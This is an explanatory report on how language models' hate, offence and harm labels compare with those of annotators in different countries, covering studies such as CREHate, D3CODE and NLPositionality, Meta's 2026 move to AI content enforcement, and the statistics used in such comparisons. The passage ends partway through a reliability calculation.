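# How language models' judgments of offensive and harmful content compare with those of local annotators across countries and languages

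## What does it mean to compare a model's harm labels with local annotators?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also label posts, comments and other programs' replies as hateful or not, offensive or not, safe or unsafe. Social media platforms use these labels to decide what to remove, researchers use them to score chatbots in safety tests, and developers use them to train other models. The labels are usually checked against human ones. But people in different countries often disagree about the same post, so a model that matches American readers well may match Singaporean or South African readers less well. To find out, researchers recruit local annotators, people from a given country or language community who label content for offensiveness, hate or harm, and compare their labels with the model's.

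### Offence, hate and harm

An offensiveness label records whether a text would insult or upset its readers. A hate speech label also requires a target. Under the United Nations' definition, the text must attack or demean a person or group for who they are, such as for their religion, ethnicity or gender. A harm label, which many safety tests call "unsafe", covers any text that could lead to damage, such as encouragement of self-harm or instructions for a weapon, whatever its tone.

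Content can be offensive, hateful or harmful without being all three. A football fan's swearing at the referee is offensive but not hateful. A courteous essay arguing that one ethnic group should lose the vote is hateful, though it contains no rude words. A polite recipe for poison is harmful, though it insults nobody. A finding about one of these labels therefore may not hold for the others.

To get a label from a model, a researcher writes a prompt with an instruction, the item and the allowed answers. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, asked GPT-4 and four other models from 2022 and 2023 whether a post was hate, and told them to answer only "a" or "b". The wording of the question and the order of the options can change a model's answer, so the team wrote five versions of the question, ran each with the options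 in both orders, and averaged the ten results.

The human annotators had a slightly different task from the models. They first read the UN definition and some sample posts. They could also answer "I don't know", which they did about 3–7% of the time, while the models had to pick one of the two letters.

### From votes to a country label

One person's verdict is weak evidence about a country, so studies collect several votes per item and use the majority verdict as the country label. Lee and colleagues used five votes per item from each country, as does the invented example below, which has six posts, two countries and one model.

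| Post | Country A: votes for "hate" | Country A label | Country B: votes for "hate" | Country B label | Model label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | hate | 5 of 5 | hate | hate |
| 2 | 4 of 5 | hate | 2 of 5 | not hate | hate |
| 3 | 3 of 5 | hate | 3 of 5 | hate | hate |
| 4 | 1 of 5 | not hate | 4 of 5 | hate | not hate |
| 5 | 0 of 5 | not hate | 1 of 5 | not hate | not hate |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | not hate | 0 of 5 | not hate | hate |

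Agreement is the share of items on which two sets of labels match. The two countries' labels match on posts 1, 3, 5 and 6, so their agreement is 4/6, or 67%. When one set comes from a model, researchers call this share accuracy. The term is slightly unfortunate because it suggests a correct answer, while the number only measures how often the model matches one group's majority. The model's accuracy is 83% against country A (five posts of six) and 50% against country B (three of six). If country A were the United States, the model would lean towards US labels, meaning that it agrees more with the American country labels than with those of other countries.

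The flag rate is the share of items that a group or a model marks as hateful or harmful. Countries A and B each flag half the posts, and the model flags two thirds. The two countries are equally strict but object to different posts. Flag rates also help interpret an accuracy gap, because a model that flags many posts tends to agree with whichever country also flags many, even if it has learned nothing about that country's sensitivities.

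Accuracy is misleading when hateful posts are rare. If 5 posts in 100 are hateful, a model that never flags anything has 95% accuracy. The F1 score avoids this problem by combining precision, the share of the model's flags that the annotators' labels confirm, with recall, the share of the posts flagged by annotators that the model also flags. The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and the score ranges from 0 to 1. The model has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 3/3 against country A's labels, which gives an F1 of 0.86. Against country B's labels, its precision is 2/4 and its recall is 2/3, which gives an F1 of 0.57.

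Krippendorff's alpha concerns the votes underneath the labels: how consistently do the annotators of one country vote? It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Observed disagreement is the share of pairs of votes on the same post that differ. Expected disagreement is the share that would differ if someone shuffled all the votes at random among the posts. An alpha of 1 means that everyone agrees on every post, and 0 means that the votes are no more consistent than shuffled ones. In country A, 33.3% of same-post pairs differ against an expected 51.7%, so alpha is about 0.36. (Country B happens to have the same value.)

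That figure is realistic for this kind of task. Lee and colleagues measured agreement of 0.46 among American annotators, 0.43 among British, 0.41 among Australian, 0.35 among South African and 0.34 among Singaporean annotators. Earlier datasets of toxic language had similar or lower values.

A low alpha affects any comparison between a model and a country's annotators. Post 3 is "hate" in both countries by three votes to two, so either label would have flipped if one of the three had voted differently. The more such close calls a country has, the less reliably any model can match its labels, however well the model reflects local opinion. Singapore's lower alpha could therefore reduce a model's accuracy there even if the model has no cultural bias. Lee and colleagues addressed this by scoring the model again on only the posts where all of a country's annotators agreed. Another remedy is to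 check whether the two countries' panels disagree more than panels that randomly mix annotators from both countries.

### Three study designs

The cleanest way to isolate the audience's effect on harm labels is to show the same English text to readers in several countries. Lee and colleagues did this with CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 posts, each labelled by people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore and South Africa. The first three belong to the Anglosphere, the group of culturally close English-speaking countries. Because the text is the same, differences between country labels must come from the annotators, either from their views or from chance in who was picked to label. However, the design leaves out people who don't read English, and the posts tend to be American because 980 of them came from an older collection that mainly reflects North America.

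A "non-hate" label can be ambiguous. One CREHate post is a joke about trees in Harlem that only makes sense to someone who knows Harlem is a historically Black part of New York. The label was "hate" in four countries and "non-hate" in South Africa. The South African annotators may have found the joke tolerable or may not have understood it, and either would produce the same label.

With parallel content, researchers translate the same items into several languages, and speakers of each language label their own version. This can show whether a model's lean towards US labels persists when the text is in Arabic or Hindi. But the language and the audience change together, so a drop in accuracy may reflect the model's weaker command of the language more than readers' norms. Offensive words are also hard to translate. A slur may have no equivalent, or only a milder one, and may target a group that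 the new readers never think about.

Locally written content consists of posts by users in the country concerned, with its own slang, targets and events. It comes closest to what a moderation system has to handle. CREHate includes some locally written posts. To collect them, Lee and colleagues asked residents of Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore and South Africa which groups people there commonly attack and with what words. They then searched local Reddit forums and the YouTube comments of local news channels for those terms, and kept 150 posts per country. One Singaporean post mocks the repeal of "377A". To understand it, a reader needs to know that 377A was the section of Singapore's penal code that criminalised sex between men.

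Scores on local content are usually hard to compare across countries. In most datasets of this kind, only local people label local posts, often under their own guidelines, so 85% accuracy in one country and 70% in another may just mean that the second set of posts was harder. A low score could also come from unfamiliar slang, missing knowledge of events, noisy labels, or a real difference in norms. CREHate avoids part of this problem because annotators from all five countries labelled the local posts too, but that was possible only because they all read English.

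### Country as a stand-in for culture

Nearly all of these studies use annotators' nationality as a proxy for culture. Lee and colleagues equate the two as a starting point and acknowledge that this leaves out the variety within each country. Their description of the annotators shows how much of that variety can be missed.

Of the 166 Americans, 87% were White, one was Hispanic and five (3%) were in their twenties. Of the 173 South Africans, 77% were Black and 73% were in their twenties. The Americans were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, the Singaporeans through Tictag and the others through Prolific, three online marketplaces for small paid tasks with different kinds of workers. A gap between the American and South African labels could partly reflect differences between middle-aged and young people, or between workers on two marketplaces. Across the whole dataset, race, gender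 and education were each associated with statistically significant differences in labels, as was country.

Every Singaporean annotator is listed as "Asian", a category that combines Chinese, Malay and Indian Singaporeans, and some of the posts insult Malays. The panel's majority judgment may well be the majority judgment of one ethnic group.

It still makes sense to measure a country's majority label, because governments regulate speech by country and platforms often organise their reviewers by country or language. But the "US labels" in CREHate come from a mostly White panel of online workers, largely in their thirties to fifties, so a model that agrees more with the US labels agrees more with that panel in particular.

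### Meta's move to AI enforcement

The question became more important in practice in 2026, because the largest social media company is handing much of its content review to language models. In March, Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that more advanced AI systems would enforce its rules in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from around 80 languages, and that it would rely less on outside vendors for this work. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), the new tools run on large language models, and the outside moderators come from firms such as Accenture. The 98% figure is the share of people online whose languages are covered, and it doesn't measure how well the systems work in each language.

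Meta's rollout has started but is far from complete, according to its own pages. The announcement put deployment "over the next few years". In the accompanying policy page, *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta still called the work an experiment and promised to switch only where the AI consistently beat existing methods. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published the same day, said the company was beginning to deploy the systems. By the middle of the year, Meta was clearly using them for at least one kind of content. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits language models with a fall in the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026.

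Press accounts suggest a faster pace. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026) summarises a June Financial Times report that language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review, and that Meta planned to reach 90% for certain content types by the end of 2026. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) interprets the same report as covering nearly all decisions on posts and ads. Heise online's narrower reading fits better with Meta's statements that people will keep making the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts.

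Meta judges whether its models are good enough by comparing their decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, under one set of rules for the whole world. heise online cites internal tests in which the models made 13% fewer errors than humans and found 10% more violations, and adds that Meta trained them partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. An "error" here is a departure from Meta's rules as Meta interprets them, not a disagreement with local annotators. The two standards overlap, though, because applying the rules still requires someone to decide whether a given word is a slur in Johannesburg or whether a comment in Singapore is sarcastic.

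The published figures do not show how well the models handle such cases. Meta reports enforcement precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. These are global averages that combine human and automated enforcement, and precision does not measure how many hateful posts stay up. Meta is also starting to use AI to estimate how much violating content remains on its platforms. If that AI misreads the same local slang as the enforcement models, the estimate will miss the same posts.

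Writing for the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues urged the company in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* to publish how its models perform across cultures and conflict zones. In August, India's government asked Meta to ensure human review, warning that keyword-based takedowns can remove legitimate posts without regard to context, Business Standard's *Need a human touch* (2026) reported.

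Developers also use a model's harm labels as feedback when they train other models. A reply labelled harmful gets a lower score, which makes the model in training less likely to produce similar replies. If the labels lean towards American judgments, the new model can learn the same lean and apply it in conversations with users in other countries.

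## How much do people in different countries disagree about what is offensive?

US annotators judge offensiveness differently from annotators in other countries, mostly on borderline posts and posts about social groups. But people within one country also disagree, usually by more than countries differ on average.

### Agreement within and across regions

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found 4,554 English-language comments. The countries fall into eight regions, including Latin America, Sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere (China and the East Asian countries it historically influenced). They balanced the raters by age and gender, and at least three people from every region rated each comment.

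To test whether raters in a region share a distinct view, the team compared how consistently they judge the same comments (within-group agreement) with how consistently their ratings match those of people elsewhere (cross-group agreement). Within-group agreement divided by cross-group agreement is 1 if raters agree with outsiders as much as with each other, and more than 1 if they agree more with each other.

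Raters from Sub-Saharan Africa agreed with each other 1.36 times as much as they agreed with outsiders. This would be the ratio if, for example, agreement were 0.34 within the region and 0.25 with outsiders. The ratio for the Sinosphere was 1.00, so raters there agreed with each other no more than with outsiders. This doesn't show that East Asian raters share a worldwide consensus, because agreement could be equally low within the region and with outsiders.

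Annotators from different regions disagreed most about comments that name social groups. This is plausible because the same religious or ethnic group can be a familiar majority in one country and a distrusted minority in another. The finding suggests that people in different countries will disagree more about hate speech, which by definition targets a group, than about swearing.

*D3CODE* probably understates the differences between whole populations because all the comments are in English. Egyptians or Brazilians who can judge the tone of an English comment are likely to be better educated and more used to American media than most people in their countries.

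### Agreement at the extremes

*Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman et al., 2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 kinds of harmful content, from clickbait to child exploitation. Participants read the survey in their country's main language. Each saw a random half of the 66 kinds, described in short scenarios, such as a post that calls people from a certain country insects. For each scenario, they wrote down how much they would fine the person who posted the content and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers rescaled the amounts to make them comparable, averaged them into a severity score, and ranked the 66 harms for each country.

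The rankings were similar but far from identical. Rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.63 between Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 between India and the Philippines. The American ranking was closest to Brazil's (0.88) and the Philippines' (0.84), and furthest from Vietnam's (0.65). Two non-Western countries can therefore differ from each other more than either differs from the United States, as Egypt and Vietnam did.

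Countries' rankings of 66 harms, with 1 as the most severe, were most alike at the top and bottom. Every country put at least one harm to vulnerable groups, such as children, in its top six, and ranked clickbait last or second to last. The rankings varied much more in the middle. Sexual content had a median rank of 21.5 in Egypt and 43.5 in Vietnam, and violence had a median rank of 23 in the United States and 46 in the Philippines. For 18 of the harms, the highest and lowest ranks that countries gave were at least 33 places apart.

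Some of these gaps are smaller than they look. Severity scores rose by only about 1.5–3% from one rank to the next, so items ten places apart can have fairly similar scores. Each score is also based on only about 100 people per country. The largest gaps, 45 places for both the sexualisation of minors and depictions of self-injury, are probably too wide to explain this way. Jiang and colleagues also warn that the categories come from American platforms, so the survey may leave out harms that matter elsewhere and have no name in English.

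Individuals show the same pattern as countries. *Online hate ratings vary by extremes* (Salminen, Almerekhi and colleagues, 2019) analysed 5,665 ratings of 1,133 social media comments and found that people agreed more about comments at either end of the hate scale than about those in the middle.

Measured agreement between countries therefore depends heavily on which posts annotators are shown. If the posts are all either blatant slurs or harmless small talk, annotators everywhere will agree, and a model can score well against every country's labels. The same annotators will disagree much more about borderline posts.

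### Culture beyond age, gender and ethnicity

Differences between countries could partly reflect demographic differences between their annotators, such as the difference in age between CREHate's American and South African annotators. To try to separate the two, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked for safety datasets that record both raters' demographics and where they come from. They found only eight among 1,062 candidates, including D3CODE, CREHate and the survey by Jiang and colleagues.

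Saakyan and colleagues grouped countries into cultural zones, such as "English-Speaking", "Confucian" and "African-Islamic", instead of comparing them individually. The zones come from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about topics such as religion, family, authority and tolerance.

They then used regression to predict each rating. The basic version accounted for how harshly people in general judge the item and how strict the rater is across all items. They then added the rater's age, gender and, where available, ethnicity, and finally the cultural zone. If adding the zone improves the predictions by more than expected from chance, it contains information that the demographics don't.

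It did so in six of the eight datasets. The last column of the table shows the share of rater variance (the remaining spread in strictness between raters) that disappeared when the researchers added the zone to the demographics.

| Dataset | What people judged | Raters | Did the zone improve predictions? | Reduction in rater variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 379 | Yes | 18.5% |
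| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 119 | Yes | 6.5% |
| D3CODE | Offensiveness of comments | 4,309 | Yes | 4.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Severity of kinds of harm | 1,416 | Yes | 3.2% |
| CREHate | Hate in online posts | 1,039 | Yes | 1.1% |
| PRISM | Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,303 | Yes | 1.1% |
| NLPositionality | Hate in short texts | 505 | No | 2.1% |
| DIVE | Safety of AI-generated images | 636 | No | None |

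The average reduction is just under 5%, but it falls to 2.7% without CulturalFrames. In that dataset, raters from each culture judged a different set of images, so part of the apparent difference between raters may come from the images.

The two negative results aren't strong evidence against a cultural effect. In NLPositionality, 97% of the raters belonged to a single zone, so there were few raters from other zones to compare them with. The DIVE raters all lived in the United Kingdom or the United States and differed mainly in where they were born, which overlaps with ethnicity. The choice of proxy for culture also matters. Without controls for demographics, zones based on country of birth predicted DIVE's ratings, but zones based on nationality didn't. CREHate records only nationality, so its small figure may understate the role of culture.

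D3CODE provides the clearest evidence of which zones are stricter, because it has by far the most ratings and a balanced panel. On its scale, which starts at 0 (not offensive), raters in English-speaking countries averaged about 0.9. Ratings were about 0.3 points higher in the African-Islamic and Latin American zones and about 0.2 points lower in the Confucian zone.

These averages hide gender and age differences within each zone, which don't always run in the same direction. Women gave ratings about 0.26 points higher than men of the same age group in English-speaking countries, but about 0.28 points lower in the Confucian zone. People over 50 were slightly more lenient than those under 30 in English-speaking countries but clearly stricter in the African-Islamic zone. So recruiting more women or older people could make one country's labels stricter and another's more lenient. The other seven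 datasets showed no reliable sign that the effects of gender or age vary by zone, but none of them had balanced the raters' age and gender within each zone.

### Individual and national variation

Cultural zone explains little of the variation between raters, and an earlier study found a similar pattern for countries. In *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual* (Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues, 2018), crowd workers from 50 countries rated the same social media comments for toxicity, producing 18,125 ratings. The differences between countries were highly statistically significant, but individuals differed more than countries did. The study recommended that systems for scoring hate take account of the individual user.

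In D3CODE, too, nearly all the variation in raters' strictness was between people in the same cultural zone. When Saakyan and colleagues took culture into account, the variance between raters fell only from 0.43 to 0.41. The zone explained about 1% of all the variation in ratings, including the differences between comments. A person's country is therefore a poor guide to how that person will react to a comment. According to earlier research that Saakyan and colleagues cite, individual moral values predict safety ratings better than demographic groups do, but collecting them for every rater is expensive.

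That 1% can still reverse a country's label. Suppose 55% of people in one country and 45% in another find a comment offensive. Country explains only 1% of the variation in votes on that comment, but the two majority verdicts are opposite. A majority vote on a big enough panel largely cancels out individual differences, but not a shared national tendency.

In the same example, a panel of five random people from the first country would match the country's majority view only 59% of the time, and a panel of 101 would match it about 84% of the time. The individual variation that Salminen and colleagues found is a good reason to distrust a country label on any single close post, including CREHate's five-vote labels. It is a weaker objection to comparisons over hundreds of posts, where such errors tend to average out.

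The regression also misses some disagreement, because it measures whether people in one zone are stricter overall. Two groups can be equally strict but object to different things, like the two countries in the previous section's invented example. These differences don't appear in the rater variance, so researchers have to compare the groups' verdicts comment by comment to find them.

### Comments that only one group of countries finds harmful

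Saakyan and colleagues made this comparison across four groups of countries, a coarser division than the cultural zones. The groups are quadrants formed by two World Values Survey scales. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and political participation. The researchers call an item culturally sensitive if a majority in one quadrant would probably consider it harmful but majorities in the other three would not.

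One comment in D3CODE calls something disgusting and asks how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church will need to "wise up". All five raters from the traditional, self-expression quadrant marked it as harmful, and none of the eight from the secular, self-expression quadrant did. The test turns these votes into a score in three steps:

1. It starts by assuming that any share of people in a quadrant, from 0% to 100%, is equally likely to find the comment harmful. After five votes out of five, the probability that a majority in the traditional quadrant finds it harmful is 1 − (1/2)⁶, or 0.984.
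2. After no votes out of eight, the same probability for the secular quadrant is (1/2)⁹, or 0.002. The probability that a majority there does *not* find the comment harmful is therefore 0.998.
3. Multiplying 0.984 by 0.998 gives a score of about 0.98 for these two quadrants.

With more quadrants, the calculation multiplies in the probability for each of the others in the same way. A quadrant counts only if it has at least three raters who are not all of the same gender or age group (or ethnicity, where the data allow).

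Objections don't always come from more traditional countries. One post in the CREHate dataset praises Uganda for fighting "violent homosexuality". In the secular, self-expression quadrant, 11 of 15 raters marked it as harmful, compared with one of five in the secular, survival quadrant.

With a threshold of 0.5, an average of about 10% of items were culturally sensitive in the six datasets where the test was possible. The figure was 10.9% in D3CODE, 11.1% in CREHate and 3% in the survey by Jiang and colleagues, where most people everywhere regarded most of the 66 harms as serious. With a threshold of 0.7, the average fell to about 3%.

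The lower figure is safer to quote. If four of five raters in one quadrant and two of five in another find a comment harmful, it scores 0.58 and passes the 0.5 threshold, although the panels differ by only two votes. If opinion on a comment were evenly split in both quadrants, two panels of five would pass the 0.5 threshold by chance about 30% of the time and the 0.7 threshold about 7% of the time. Opinion on most comments is less evenly split, so chance produces fewer false alarms, but it probably accounts for a good part of the 10%.

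The definition also leaves out some disagreement. A comment doesn't count as culturally sensitive if two quadrants find it harmful and two don't, or if three do and one doesn't. The definition is designed to detect harms that a panel would miss if it left out one part of the world.

In both D3CODE and DICES-990, the harms that other raters missed were mainly those seen by raters in the traditional, survival quadrant, which includes India. Of D3CODE's 485 sensitive comments, 289 were harmful only to raters in that quadrant, and 126 only to raters in the secular, self-expression one. DICES-990 contains 990 chatbot conversations rated in the United States and India. Of its 130 sensitive items, 107 were unsafe only to Indian raters and 23 only to American raters. A model that reproduced the American verdicts perfectly would therefore more often pass conversations that Indian raters consider unsafe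 than flag ones they consider safe.

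## Whose labels do models match when everyone reads the same English posts?

In the most careful test so far, which covered models from 2022 and 2023, GPT-4 matched American labels most often and Singaporean labels least often, with a gap of six percentage points. Other models showed a smaller gap or a different pattern across countries. No one appears to have published a repeat of the test on a general-purpose model from 2025 or 2026.

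The test used CREHate, the five-country dataset of English posts from Lee and colleagues.

### The posts and the annotators

CREHate contains far more contested material than an ordinary comment section. Its 980 older posts come from SBIC, a public collection of toxic posts from Twitter, Reddit and two hate sites. Lee and colleagues sampled them so that about two thirds were hateful and the main types of target, such as ethnic and religious groups, appeared equally often.

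For the 600 local posts, the researchers drew 300 comments per country and asked two people from that country to label each one. They kept 50 comments that neither person called hate, 50 that one did and 50 that both did. Two local readers had therefore already disagreed about a third of the local posts before the main study began, which probably lowered the agreement between countries.

Lee and colleagues told annotators to label posts from their own cultural perspective and to consider how people of their nationality would see them. Each batch of 15 posts also contained four attention checks. Two specified the answer to give, and two were posts on which all earlier annotators had agreed. They discarded the work of anyone who failed a check, which may have removed a few sincere dissenters along with careless workers.

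The panels also differed in size. The five votes per post came from 405 people in the United Kingdom (about 20 votes each) but only 103 in Singapore (about 77 each), so the Singaporean labels depend more on who happened to take part.

### How often the five countries agree

All five country labels match on 56.2% of posts, and four of the five match on another 25.5%. The labels split three to two on the remaining 18% or so. Agreement between pairs of countries averages 78.8% and ranges from 74.0% (Singapore and South Africa) to 83.7% (Australia and the United Kingdom).

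Most of the disagreement between country labels comes from individual differences and small panels rather than from nationality. To measure this, Lee and colleagues ignored nationality and drew two panels of five at random from each post's 25 votes. They compared the panels' majority verdicts across the whole dataset and repeated the procedure 100,000 times. The mixed panels agreed on 81% of posts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Two mixed panels therefore disagree on about 19% of posts, compared with about 21% for two countries.

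The national differences are still real. Agreement between Singapore and South Africa is more than eight standard deviations below the average for mixed panels, and agreement between Australia and the United Kingdom is three standard deviations above it. Countries also differ in strictness. In eight of the ten pairs, the number of posts that only the first country calls hate differs significantly from the number that only the second does (McNemar's test).

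Lee and colleagues link these patterns to culture using an index of cultural distance built from an older survey of work-related values. Countries that are further apart on the index agree less about hate speech, with a correlation of −0.66 across the ten pairs. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the correlation mainly reflects how unusual Singapore's labels are. The four pairs that include Singapore have distances above 2, and the other six have distances below 0.5. The index also places Singapore closer to South Africa than to the three Anglosphere countries, yet Singapore's labels agree least with South Africa's.

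To find out why the countries disagree, two of the researchers read 400 of the 692 disputed posts and assigned each a likely reason. Ambiguity accounted for 44.3% of the reasons and subjectivity for 37.5%. The most common specific reason was sarcasm, followed by personal opinions on divisive topics and by swearing. These reasons are educated guesses based on the text of the posts, and the two researchers' initial choices agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

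Local knowledge can affect how annotators label a post. One British comment uses "pikey", a slur for Travellers. The label was "hate" everywhere except Australia, where annotators may not have known the word. A Singaporean comment complains that Malays act "holier than thou". Australian and British annotators labelled it "hate", but the Singaporean label was "non-hate". Being close to a conflict can make annotators more lenient, especially if few of them belong to the group under attack.

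### GPT-4's lean towards US labels

Lee and colleagues scored five models against each country's labels. Two were the November 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and the other three were openly available. The table shows each model's percent accuracy on all 1,580 posts.

| Model | United States | United Kingdom | Australia | South Africa | Singapore | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
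| GPT-4 | 80.64 | 79.66 | 78.02 | 78.03 | 74.65 | 5.99 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.62 | 72.47 | 72.39 | 69.28 | 71.94 | 3.19 |
| Orca 2 | 69.09 | 69.99 | 69.80 | 68.80 | 68.61 | 1.38 |
| Flan-T5 | 67.49 | 68.58 | 68.28 | 68.35 | 68.15 | 1.09 |
| OPT | 69.29 | 66.25 | 64.68 | 66.94 | 64.11 | 5.18 |

The weaker models did not do much better than a rule of always answering "not hate", which would match a typical country's labels about 55% of the time. The F1 scores between countries imply that annotators in a typical country labeled about 45% of the posts as hate.

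The most quoted figure for GPT-4's gap is 6.79 points, which Lee and colleagues give as the maximum. It applies only to the 980 SBIC posts, where GPT-4 scored 82.13% on American labels and 75.34% on Singaporean ones. The gap was 4.67 points on the 600 local posts and 5.99 points on the whole dataset.

GPT-4's lean was therefore larger on the posts from mainly American sources. One possible reason is that SBIC, including its labels from American and Canadian workers, had been public since 2020. If GPT-4's training data included some of those labels, its answers would match American readers better on these posts.

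The gap between American and Singaporean accuracy can only come from posts that the two countries label differently. Judging by the agreement figures for other pairs, these are 18% to 23% of the dataset. GPT-4 must have matched the American label on about 65% of them and the Singaporean label on about 35%. With 1,580 posts, the margin of error on the 5.99-point gap is a little under 2.5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in which posts were chosen. A different group of 103 Singaporeans might still have produced a different gap.

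British labels match American ones on about 82% of posts and Singaporean ones on about 77%, a gap of about five points. GPT-4's gap in favour of US labels is only slightly larger. A model that judged like an ordinary British reader would produce nearly the same gap, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 had learned specifically American norms.

### Exceptions to the Anglosphere pattern

Lee and colleagues conclude that current models tend to be more accurate on the labels of Anglosphere countries. Their table supports this only in part. GPT-4 did as well on South African labels as on Australian ones, so its lower accuracy outside the Anglosphere comes from Singapore. GPT-3.5 matched Singaporean labels better than American ones. The accuracy of Orca 2 and Flan-T5 barely differed between countries. OPT matched American labels best, but it matched South African labels second best, ahead of British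 and Australian ones.

On the local posts, Flan-T5 showed the opposite pattern, scoring highest on Singaporean labels (64.55%) and lowest on American ones (58.72%). That gap is about as large as GPT-4's on the whole dataset.

Noise in the Singaporean labels doesn't seem to fully explain why GPT-4 is less accurate on them than on American labels. On posts where all five of a country's annotators agreed, its accuracy rose to 95.25% on American labels but only to 87.11% on Singaporean ones, so the gap grew to about eight points. South Africa's annotators agreed with each other about as little as Singapore's, but GPT-4 scored 92.82% on the posts they labeled unanimously.

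Lee and colleagues infer from this that the bias lies in the model's processing, but their evidence doesn't establish that. Each country's annotators were unanimous about a different set of posts, and Singapore's set may have been harder. Differences in flag rates could also create a gap, even on unanimous posts. The result also doesn't hold for GPT-3.5, which scored 85.09% on Singapore's unanimous posts and 82.60% on America's, its lowest score for any country.

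Another experiment in the same paper suggests that Singapore's labels are harder to predict in general, even for models trained on them. Lee and colleagues trained seven older, smaller language models on one country's labels at a time and tested them on the same country's labels for new posts. The average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for "hate" and "non-hate") across the seven models was 70.7 for Australia, 70.1 for the United Kingdom, 69.8 for South Africa, 69.0 for the United States and 66.3 for Singapore. The test sets held only about 240 posts, so a difference of three or four points could be chance. If the difference is real, part of GPT-4's gap comes from the labels rather than from GPT-4.

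### Naming the country in the prompt

The annotators had to judge posts as people of their nationality would, but the models' basic prompt mentioned no country. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried prompts that named a country on GPT-4. Some asked, for example, whether the post was hate "in Singapore". Others told the model that it was from Singapore, or that it should consider itself a very typical person there.

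| Country named and scored | Accuracy without a country | Accuracy with the country named |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80.64% | 80.26% |
| United Kingdom | 79.66% | 79.66% |
| Australia | 78.02% | 77.95% |
| South Africa | 78.03% | 77.44% |
| Singapore | 74.65% | 73.27% |

Accuracy didn't improve for any country, and it fell most for Singapore, where it was already lowest. Naming the United Kingdom gave a slightly better match with Singaporean labels (73.52%) than naming Singapore did.

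Naming a country changed GPT-4's labels on between 6.5% and 8% of posts, or roughly 100 to 125 of them, but didn't bring them closer to that country's labels. The name may have changed the model's answers without supplying any knowledge of what people there find hateful. Lee and colleagues suggest that background information about the country might work better, but they did not test this.

Training with country tags looked more promising. The researchers put a short country tag in front of each post and trained their smaller models on the labels from all five countries together. For the model that had done best with single-country training, macro-F1 on Singaporean labels rose from 67.5 to 73.5. This version also trained on five times as many labelled examples, so the gain can't be attributed to the tag alone. Some other models got worse for some countries.

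### Volunteers from 87 countries

CREHate covers only five countries. An earlier project, *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023), reached many more but collected far fewer judgments from most of them. It recruited volunteers through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn about themselves. By May 2023, 1,096 people from 87 countries had contributed 16,299 annotations.

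In the project's hate speech task, volunteers labeled 300 short texts as "hate speech", "not sure" or "not hate speech". The texts came from Dynahate, a dataset for which annotators had written examples of subtle hate. In the social acceptability task, volunteers rated 300 situations, such as telling a woman what to do, from "very bad" to "very good". These ratings measure moral approval of actions, so they are only indirect evidence of how people label harmful content.

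Santy and colleagues grouped volunteers by the cultural zone of the country where they had lived longest. They averaged each zone's ratings of each text and correlated these averages with GPT-4's answers.

| Zone | Hate speech: ratings | Hate speech: correlation with GPT-4 | Acceptability: ratings | Acceptability: correlation with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 4,025 | 0.41 | 8,289 | 0.74 |
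| Confucian | 154 | 0.52 | 528 | 0.74 |
| Baltic | 54 | 0.46 | 140 | 0.71 |
| Protestant Europe | 387 | 0.34 | 706 | 0.67 |
| African-Islamic | 234 | 0.25 | 316 | 0.47 |
| Catholic Europe | 183 | 0.21 | 452 | 0.68 |
| West and South Asia | 116 | 0.21 | 413 | 0.59 |
| Latin America | 65 | 0.17 | 281 | 0.47 |
| Orthodox Europe | 139 | 0.13 | 426 | 0.67 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets and models align mostly with Western, White, college-educated and younger people. GPT-4's hate speech judgments fit this pattern less well, aligning more closely with volunteers from the Confucian and Baltic zones than with English-speaking volunteers, who ranked third. The high Confucian figure is also a reason not to extend CREHate's Singapore result to East Asia as a whole, although it comes from only 154 ratings.

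The bigger problem is that about three quarters of the volunteers' hate speech ratings came from the English-speaking zone, or roughly 13 per text, while most other zones supplied less than one per text. (The 97% in the previous section refers to the smaller set of raters that Saakyan and colleagues analysed.) An average of 13 ratings is much more stable than a single rating, so it will correlate better with almost anything.

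A rough calculation shows how much this matters:

1. Krippendorff's alpha among English-speaking volunteers was 0.40. Taking this as the reliability of a single rating, the average of 13 ratings has a reliability of 13 × 0.40 / (1 + 12 × 0.40), or about 0.90.
2. Correlations shrink with the square root of reliability. Replacing the 13 ratings with one therefore multiplies the correlation by √(0.40/0.90), or about 0.67.
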